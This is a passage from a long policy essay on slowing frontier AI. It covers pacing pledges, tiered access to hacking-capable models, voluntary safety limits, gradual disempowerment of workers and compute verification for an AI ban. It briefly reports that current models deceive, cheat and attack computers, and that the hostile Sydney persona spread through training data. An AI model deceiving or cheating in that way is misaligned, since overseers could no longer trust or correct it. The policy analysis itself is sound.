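On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. In September, Amodei called for slowing it immediately.

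*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter to the later steps because a company has little reason to wait if it can't tell whether its rivals are waiting too.

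He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models they had. Researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a late pause, except that training would continue. The attraction for the public is that safety research could catch up while useful products kept arriving. People would also have more time to decide how society should use AI.

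Competition law is an obstacle to agreements among AI companies to slow down. Rivals who agree to hold back products are normally acting as a cartel, usually at customers' expense. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from cooperation that would benefit everyone. A writer in Lawfare says the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Thayer, in Townhall, calls the industry's request for an exemption "dubious". A broad exemption could hurt ordinary people, since companies might use it to delay a cheap product as well as a dangerous one. A regulator could guard against that by approving and publishing each agreement.

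Governments have been less enthusiastic than the companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, while the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US and China later agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which may help them avoid a crisis but does not slow either country's research.

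Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because AI could bring great benefits, and because he thinks people can build it safely. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If they all did, the worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply, so any remaining disagreement with supporters of a global ban would be about AI's benefits and whether people can build it safely.

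IFP, a Washington think tank, objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. The steps Anthropic announced in November suggest what it might mean. The company delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). But Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one of the extra years he hoped for in September.

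Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, in The Straits Times, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every four months and the wait delayed the next one by its full length, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12% and 90 days by 75%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

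The delay had some practical use. Anthropic says it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the date when training was supposed to start, so outsiders can't check the original schedule. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

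According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. For ordinary people, such a slowdown could be as bad as the partial bans described earlier.

Thayer instead proposes that each company devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving users. He cites an estimate that companies now devote less than 40% to this. His rule would give the public more from existing models, but it would limit the share of computing power spent on development, not the amount. If a company now spends 60% on development and cuts that to 25%, the amount will be back to its original level once the company's total computing power has grown 2.4-fold.

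### Letting defenders go first

Under tiered access, a developer gives a new ability to some people earlier than others, or in a stronger form. If tests show that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, vetted organisations first use it to find flaws in their own programs and send fixes to their users. The public gets the model later, with safeguards that block attacks. People who never use the model still benefit if their bank or hospital fixes its software before criminals have a comparable tool.

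Anthropic tried tiered access with Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported in April that the company worried the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and promises up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that new partners had to meet its security requirements and that all of them had software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

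| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February to early April | Anthropic, which was holding the model back | Tech Trenches |
| 7 April | Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic; Nolan |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Anthropic |
| After the June export controls | At first nobody, then a set of American organisations that the government had approved | Anthropic |
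| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply for the newest version | Anthropic |

The public also got a version, called Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed its Fable models to offer Mythos-level abilities with safeguards in risky areas. The latest Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. On a test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%, so the gap on that task was very small. These are the company's own figures, and the gap must be larger for work that the safeguards block. A small laboratory studying proteins for the heart patient might have to apply for full access before it could do what a larger, approved laboratory was already doing.

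OpenAI put similar limits on GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking ability (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI released the model to selected organisations on 3 September and said paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen these limits for more users through its Daybreak programme. An office worker who wants a letter drafted loses almost nothing, but a self-employed security tester could lose a lot of work to an approved firm.

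The clearest sign of a benefit for outsiders is that the first Mythos partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. This is Anthropic's count, and it measures discoveries rather than attacks prevented. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws. A published repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If the farmer's cheap phone no longer gets updates, the repair could leave her less safe than before.

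Choosing who gets access first is also a problem. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced security tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, its 200 or so partners made up about one in a thousand of them. The June group included water, power and healthcare organisations, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that many schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the capacity to defend themselves. The export controls showed that vetted users could also lose access if a government ordered it, and foreign partners had no vote in electing that government.

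### How much time defenders have

A head start is useful only until attackers get a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

Open-weight models matter most here because users can remove their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's abilities, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to eight months that December. Both estimates concern general ability, and the lag in hacking could differ, since a model may do well on school mathematics long before it can plan an attack on a bank.

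If the partners' 10,000 flaws were divided evenly, each partner would have about 200 to repair. With a three-month head start, it would have to repair about three every working day, compared with slightly more than one a day over eight months. Partners would also keep finding new flaws, and their customers would still have to install the repairs.

A short lag improves the farmer's access to AI, because she could soon run a model almost as strong as the restricted one if she had the hardware, but it makes her less safe if her clinic has not repaired its computers by then. The Knight First Amendment Institute concludes that governments should prioritise better defences if restrictions can gain only a few months. That conclusion is fair for ordinary hacking, where a few months can still be worth having, but it is less reassuring for an attack from which society could not recover.

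### What happened with encryption

Today's argument about access resembles a 1990s dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read them. The American government feared that criminals and foreign states would use it to hide. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In practice, they could easily export only products with keys of up to 40 binary digits, while Americans could use much longer ones at home. Prosecutors also investigated Phil Zimmermann after PGP, his free encryption program, had spread abroad over the internet.

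In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. The public would have had strong protection from everyone except the state, provided the agencies kept the keys safe and released them only when the law allowed.

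Neither policy worked well. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to break one using ordinary networked computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. American companies complained that foreign rivals could sell stronger products. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the Clipper chip's police access while keeping the encryption, and few people bought telephones that contained the chip.

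Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in 1996. Some courts began to treat computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment, and the government lifted most of the export limits in 2000. Strong encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The weak export versions outlasted the policy, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using them.

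The export limits on encryption weakened ordinary people's protection more than they stopped determined criminals, who could download PGP. Open-weight models can spread in the same way. But Zimmermann could write PGP on his own, whereas training a frontier model requires a large data centre, so governments have a better chance of controlling AI before its release. Encryption also can't be used to break into another person's computer. Its history supports sharing defensive tools widely, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had a strong hacking agent.

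### Whether companies keep voluntary limits

People who want much stronger limits on AI reply that companies will abandon voluntary restraint when it becomes expensive. Their best example is Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

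The reasoning resembles the case against one country stopping alone, since the public would still face the rivals' models. But a leading company rarely has a large lead, so the exception could apply most of the time. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has since said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches calls this a pledge the company will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

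The other evidence supports a less pessimistic view, because companies clearly do give up some advantage for safety. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei says it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In November it announced the six-week delay without waiting for its rivals. Such decisions still protect ordinary people only weakly, because the company that sets a limit can also change it, as Anthropic did in February.

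A legal limit would remove much of the competitive pressure among American companies, since all of them would have to wait. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but doubts that Anthropic will support such a law. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state AI laws. The draft would also have let the government block models only when they posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm.

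Amodei has since promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by having someone write the bill the essay describes and then ask Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. The bill would have to settle questions that companies now decide for themselves, including who can end a delay and which uses of a new model count as safety research.

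## Whether people keep bargaining power when their work is no longer needed

Licences, audits and delays are meant to stop AI from doing things its makers did not intend. Even if they work and every system does exactly what its owner asks, employers could still stop needing the office worker, and the government could stop needing her taxes. People who think engineers can control AI disagree about whether she would then have any influence left.

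### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People control them deliberately, by voting, suing, striking or taking their money elsewhere. Institutions also can't run without people, so those in charge have to keep people fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. The paper argues that the second reason may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

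Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century. If AI does the same work more cheaply, that money goes to whoever owns the AI. Competition pushes firms to switch, and so do taxes and rules that apply to employees but not to software. Students who expect AI to take over accounting may choose not to train as accountants, which leaves employers more dependent on AI.

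People might grow richer but lose their say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

Culture also depends on people, because ideas have needed human believers to spread. A movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, and this has limited the harm bad ideas can do. AI systems can write and recommend material even if nobody believes it. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce a similar character in models from other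 companies. But people spread the Sydney conversations because they found them interesting, so the case is weak evidence that culture could turn against people. This argument is the most speculative of the three.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives those people bargaining power. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can deliberately lose a file. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and automated its police would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. A leader could use automated police in a coup, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without one, as employers and ministries each made sensible decisions to save money by replacing workers with AI.

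Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution may fail to correct another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would solve the economic problem, but people who once funded the government would then depend on it for money, which would give it new power over them. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that evaded them would gain an advantage.

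History suggests that people can be needed and still have little bargaining power. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. In England, wages eventually rose and serfdom faded, despite laws meant to hold wages down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. American slaveholders depended on the work of people who had no rights. Work gives people bargaining power only if they can refuse to do it, and whether they can refuse depends on the law and on who has the weapons.

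### Governments that live on oil

Oil provides a partial test of what happens when a government stops needing its people. Oil wells employ few workers, but their revenue can fund an entire state, which political scientists then call a rentier state. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared the democracy scores of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, on a scale from 0 to 10, with each country's reliance on fuel exports five years earlier. The study controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the group of rich Western economies and the country's own past democracy score.

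A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of it. Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Ross points out that farming employs far more people and brings the state less money, so this difference is what one would expect if dependence on workers matters. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were also more democratic.

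The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross calculated that starting to export $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income had been $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. He saw no discernible effect in rich democracies such as Norway and Britain.

These comparisons could mislead if oil happens to lie under countries that would have been autocracies anyway. Ross reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested that resources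 helped democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data to argue that the relationship had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. They estimated that even after 1980, oil explained only about 3% of the variation in the producers' democracy scores.

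Other researchers doubt there is a general rule. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico became democratic after long dictatorships, and other Latin American oil producers also became democratic. Smith and Waldner think a country's institutions and the groups that support its rulers explain much of the difference between countries.

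The evidence from oil states is fairly reassuring for people in established democracies. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. The comparison with AI is incomplete, however, because rulers with oil money, such as Kuwait's, still need police officers, clerks and teachers. AI that could do those jobs would remove several kinds of dependence on people at once, which no oil state has experienced.

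It also matters who receives the profits. AI companies now keep most of the money they make, as oil companies did before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, the political danger grows when the government takes that income, as it would fully under nationalisation and partly under Sanders's plan to claim half of the largest AI companies. Norway has stayed democratic with a large state stake in its oil, but it was already a strong democracy when it found the oil.

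*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the text that AI models process, takes the oil comparison too far when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries. Their citizens are a better example of relative disempowerment, since many live comfortably on the state's money but have very little say in how they are governed. The heart patient might accept having so little say in exchange for good hospitals, but the office worker could have to live with it for 57 years.

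### Governments that needed mass armies

Rulers have also depended on ordinary people as soldiers. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes the abstract of a paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, who argue that when rulers began to rely on conscripts in the late eighteenth century, they had to win them over by providing public services, taking less for themselves and promoting a national identity. The paper is largely a theoretical model, so it is better at explaining why rulers might have made this bargain than at proving that they did.

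Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), studied why armies grew and shrank, using data they collected on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew substantially in the nineteenth century, when railways let governments move and supply huge numbers of soldiers. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such armies less useful. The French Revolution, which many historians treat as the turning point, made little difference to how many people the great powers mobilised. If conscription gave ordinary people leverage, that leverage depended partly on railways, and later inventions took it away.

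The link between armies and the vote is weaker. In 1918, during a war that required millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without such a war, and the Soviet Union had an enormous conscript army and no free elections.

The end of conscription is more useful for thinking about AI. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from anyone. But the top rate of American income tax has fallen from 94% at the end of the Second World War to 37% now. Scheve and Stasavage have argued in other work that governments taxed the rich heavily in the world wars because they were asking everyone else to fight. The cuts had other causes too, but the contrast suggests that basic rights survive a loss of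 bargaining power better than policies that any new government can change. This is only a partial test, because both governments still needed workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing conscripts.

### What has happened to jobs so far

AI has not yet made most people's work unnecessary. The clearest sign of trouble comes from payroll records studied by Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while older workers in the same jobs had fared much better. Their August 2026 update found that employment in the young group was 19% below that of its peers, but it found no widespread displacement.

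Firms could have produced the 19% gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. The gap may also have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. These changes affected young programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole firm equally. But a firm short of money may cut its junior jobs first whether or not it uses AI.

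Two other studies from 2025 found little effect on workers overall. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved some time, but their earnings and hours hardly changed. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American jobs had not changed much faster after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of earlier technologies such as the personal computer. Both studies were done before AI agents were common, so they can't show what is happening now.

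A 19% gap is serious for the office worker because it makes it harder to find a first job or leave a bad one. But employers and governments still need most adults, so Kulveit's argument remains a forecast.

### What full automation would do to wages

Economists disagree about what would happen if AI kept taking over tasks, but their models show why the effects could change suddenly. A graph in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, inspired by simulations that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024, shows wages rising for a while as machines take on more tasks, then collapsing before the machines can do everything.

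A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose each unit of output takes one unit of work, spread evenly over many tasks, all of which are necessary. People can supply one unit of work in total. Machines can supply nine, but only on the tasks they can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Work machines can supply | Output | Workers' income | Machine owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
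| None | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 95% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 95% | 99 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 99 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

When machines can do 80% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 20% and output rises fivefold. Human work is the bottleneck, so workers receive the whole gain. When machines can do 95% of the tasks, there are too few machines to do them all. People then compete with machines for the same tasks, and each unit of work pays the same whether a person or a machine does it, so wages fall back to where they started.

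With 99 units of machine work, human work on the last 5% of tasks becomes the bottleneck again, and wages rise to 20. Wages collapse permanently only when no task requires a person. The example exaggerates, because in reality machine owners earn something even when machines are plentiful, but it shows the main disagreement. People who think some valuable work will always require a person should expect wages to keep rising, while those who expect AI and robots to do all of it should expect the price of a machine to set the wage. If a system could do the office worker's job for $1 an hour, no employer would have a financial reason to pay her more.

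Wages would therefore be a poor warning that workers were about to lose their bargaining power. In the example, workers are best paid just before they stop being needed, so a government that waited for pay to fall would act too late to use that power. Total wages could also stay level while labour's share of output fell sharply. If that share fell from 60% to 10%, the economy would have to be six times as large to keep total wages the same.

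### Whether votes, shares and transfers could replace work

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can have influence without working. About three-quarters of Americans over 65 vote in presidential elections, compared with about half of those under 25, and politicians who threaten Social Security tend to regret it. President George W. Bush proposed moving part of the program into private accounts in 2005, soon after winning re-election, but Congress never voted on it.

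But her position still depends on other people's work. Employees pay for her pension, and they support the system partly because they expect to retire themselves. Officials send the payments and courts enforce her rights. Children don't work either, and they have much less influence because they can't vote. Her example therefore suggests that votes can protect people who don't work, as long as people the government still needs insist that it respect election results.

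Private property would protect fewer people. The richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the country's shares, so most families could not live on their investments. Even large fortunes may not preserve influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. If the heart patient's savings grew by 3% a year in an economy growing by 20%, her share of national wealth would halve about every four and a half years. She would be richer each year, but other people could outbid her for more things.

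A public stake in AI companies would spread ownership much more widely. An income of $50,000 a year for every American would take about half of what the economy now produces, but only about a tenth if automation made the economy five times as large. A rich enough society could easily afford this, but people with no other leverage might not be able to make the state keep paying.

Alaska has tried this on a small scale, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund that has invested part of the state's oil income since the 1970s. The dividend's popularity has kept the programme going, but voters could not protect its value. In 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year because the dividend depends on an annual decision by the legislature. An individual share that the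 government could not legally reduce would be safer, though a government that no longer needed its citizens might change the law.

Cheap personal AI could help people defend themselves by reading a lease, finding an error in a tax bill or helping thousands of strangers organise a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates to represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. This would reduce one advantage companies have always had over ordinary people, that they can afford more lawyers. But a negotiator needs something to offer or withhold, so a better argument for a pay rise won't help the office worker much if her employer no longer needs her.

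Each of these protections is stronger in a country that already has free elections and independent courts, and the farmer's country may have neither. If AI replaced the clothing workers and call-centre staff who bring in foreign money, her government would lose revenue and have no domestic AI profits to tax.

### Why workers might have to act early

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, think job losses could create enough political pressure for an enforceable international ban on advanced AI. They are responding to three philosophers who suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Accidents may come too late or never, and a company can dismiss a small one as a technical fault. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. It would also win support from unions and small businesses that have never taken an interest in AI safety, and unions have experience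 of organising across borders.

This depends on job losses being fast and visible. If automation is gradual, some workers find other jobs, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people who lose out blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred accept the uncomfortable implication that supporters of a ban might do better to allow or even speed up automation, and to oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

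They themselves call the strategy ethically dubious, though less so than letting accidents happen. It could also backfire, because mass unemployment might bring an authoritarian government to power, raise the risk of war or give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. Campaigners who had helped destroy jobs would also have trouble winning the trust of the people who lost them. Ordinary people would be the first to suffer from this plan, with no guarantee that it would lead to the ban.

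Sterri and Skjelbred's argument relies on workers, but they don't discuss how automation would weaken those workers' bargaining power. Unions can win limits on technology when employers need their members. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days and secured a 62% pay rise over six years. Their new contract also restricts automation. They could win these terms because the ports needed them to unload ships. If machines had already been doing that work, a strike would have cost the ports nothing.

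Suppose workers' anger grows with the share of them that AI has displaced, and the power of a strike grows with the share that employers still need. If the pressure workers can exert is the product of the two, it is 0.09 when AI has displaced 10% of them, peaks at 0.25 when it has displaced half, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. The formula is only an illustration, and votes don't lose their force in the same way as strikes. Even so, a movement that waited for near-total unemployment would have lost its main source of leverage, the strike. The token-tax proposal likewise argues that governments must pass redistribution into law before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

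Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that pushes society towards disaster but leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that might stop it. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail. In the same way, people who expect AI to take their jobs may restrict it before it can.

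American politics in 2026 fits his description. Polls showed wide support for slowing AI, and Democrats won Congress with proposals for stricter rules while most people still had their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the profits on lobbying and persuasion, which would make resistance harder each year. The present labour market also looks more like the gradual case that worries Sterri and Skjelbred. The losses have fallen mostly on people at the start of their careers, who have little leverage and may not know whether to blame AI or bad luck.

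### What this means for each option

Under a full ban, governments and employers would still need people for whatever the strongest permitted systems could not do. That would preserve much of the office worker's bargaining power, even if MIRI is wrong about extinction. A ban would not protect the junior jobs that existing models already threaten, because the main proposals let companies keep using those models. A temporary pause would protect the office worker only if lawmakers used the time to give people income and rights that did not depend on work. Otherwise, she would face the same problem later.

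A permanent ban also gives up more on this argument than on MIRI's. If AI would otherwise remain under control, a ban sacrifices faster medical progress and cheaper goods to prevent a loss of influence that good institutions might have prevented anyway. The heart patient, who already lives without working, has little reason to accept that trade. Redistribution would suit her better, as long as her vote still counted.

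If development proceeds, much depends on whether democracies act while workers are still needed. They could give citizens ownership that a later government could not easily take back, and require human officials in the police, the army and the courts. Requiring human officials would cost money and reduce efficiency, so competing governments would be tempted to drop the rule. Agreements between countries would help, for the same reason they would help a ban.

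If the law allowed only the state to use advanced AI, private companies would still need employees, and the government would still rely partly on their taxes. The office worker might keep her job. But the government could still automate its own staff, so she would keep her economic leverage but lose the protection of officials who might refuse an unlawful order. If the state also used its AI to run businesses and lived on their profits, it would be much closer to the oil monarchies and have less need for its people.

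A labour movement might not object to that exemption. Unions want to protect jobs, and a secret military system doesn't take many civilian ones, so a ban that unions helped to write could easily exempt the armed forces. Supporters who want the ban to bind governments would have to secure that separately. The farmer would have the least influence, because her work gives her no leverage over the governments making the decision.

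## Whether a ban would hold, and what enforcing it would cost in liberty

A ban that binds governments helps ordinary people only if somebody can catch a government breaking it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into three jobs: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They think a well-run system could do the first two today. But a cheating government would use hidden chips, which get harder to find as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

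### What inspectors could see

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could track every chip from the factory to the data center, and governments could halt production at a handful of sites if they lost track of the chips.

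Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all the smaller ones. They admit their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

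The table shows what a hidden site could do if each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the speed assumed earlier.

| Hidden H100s | Power | What might give the site away | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 9½ months |
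| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A power supply and cooling plant on an industrial scale | 7 hours | 3 days |

A site with 1,000 chips could break the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about a month, and satellites would probably miss it.

A determined government could hide a bigger site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre. Electricity records might not help either, because the government could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce enough power for 100,000 H100s.

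Inspectors could also try to account for the chips that have been made. Manufacturers have produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that better tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips each. To be sure that fewer than 10,000 were missing, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.95% of the total. Police with access to sales records could account for a much larger share than outside researchers have, unless they worked for the government that was hiding the chips.

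Foreign intelligence agencies would therefore matter a great deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that they have found secret nuclear sites before, citing Israel's destruction of an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007. Agencies could also watch for leading AI researchers who suddenly change their habits. But a reactor takes years to build, whereas a government could install a few thousand chips in an existing factory.

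### What they would miss

Several small sites can share one training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. It also cites research in which developers trained large models over connections 100 times slower than usual. Milton Mueller, an internet-governance scholar, concludes that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governments could restrict it only by controlling distributed computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. His conclusion is too strong while the largest training runs still need large data centres. But if training keeps moving to smaller sites, inspectors will have to look at those sites or at internet traffic, and both bring them closer to ordinary users.

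Finished models are even harder to find than chips. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers save many copies during training. A government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

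A ban is therefore much easier to enforce before anyone has trained a dangerous model than after. Peter Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could automate AI research, even if it couldn't do great harm directly. Since nobody can tell when models have reached that point, he advises governments to act early.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, a 27th as many. To keep blocking it, regulators would have to lower a 10²⁵ limit by the same factor.

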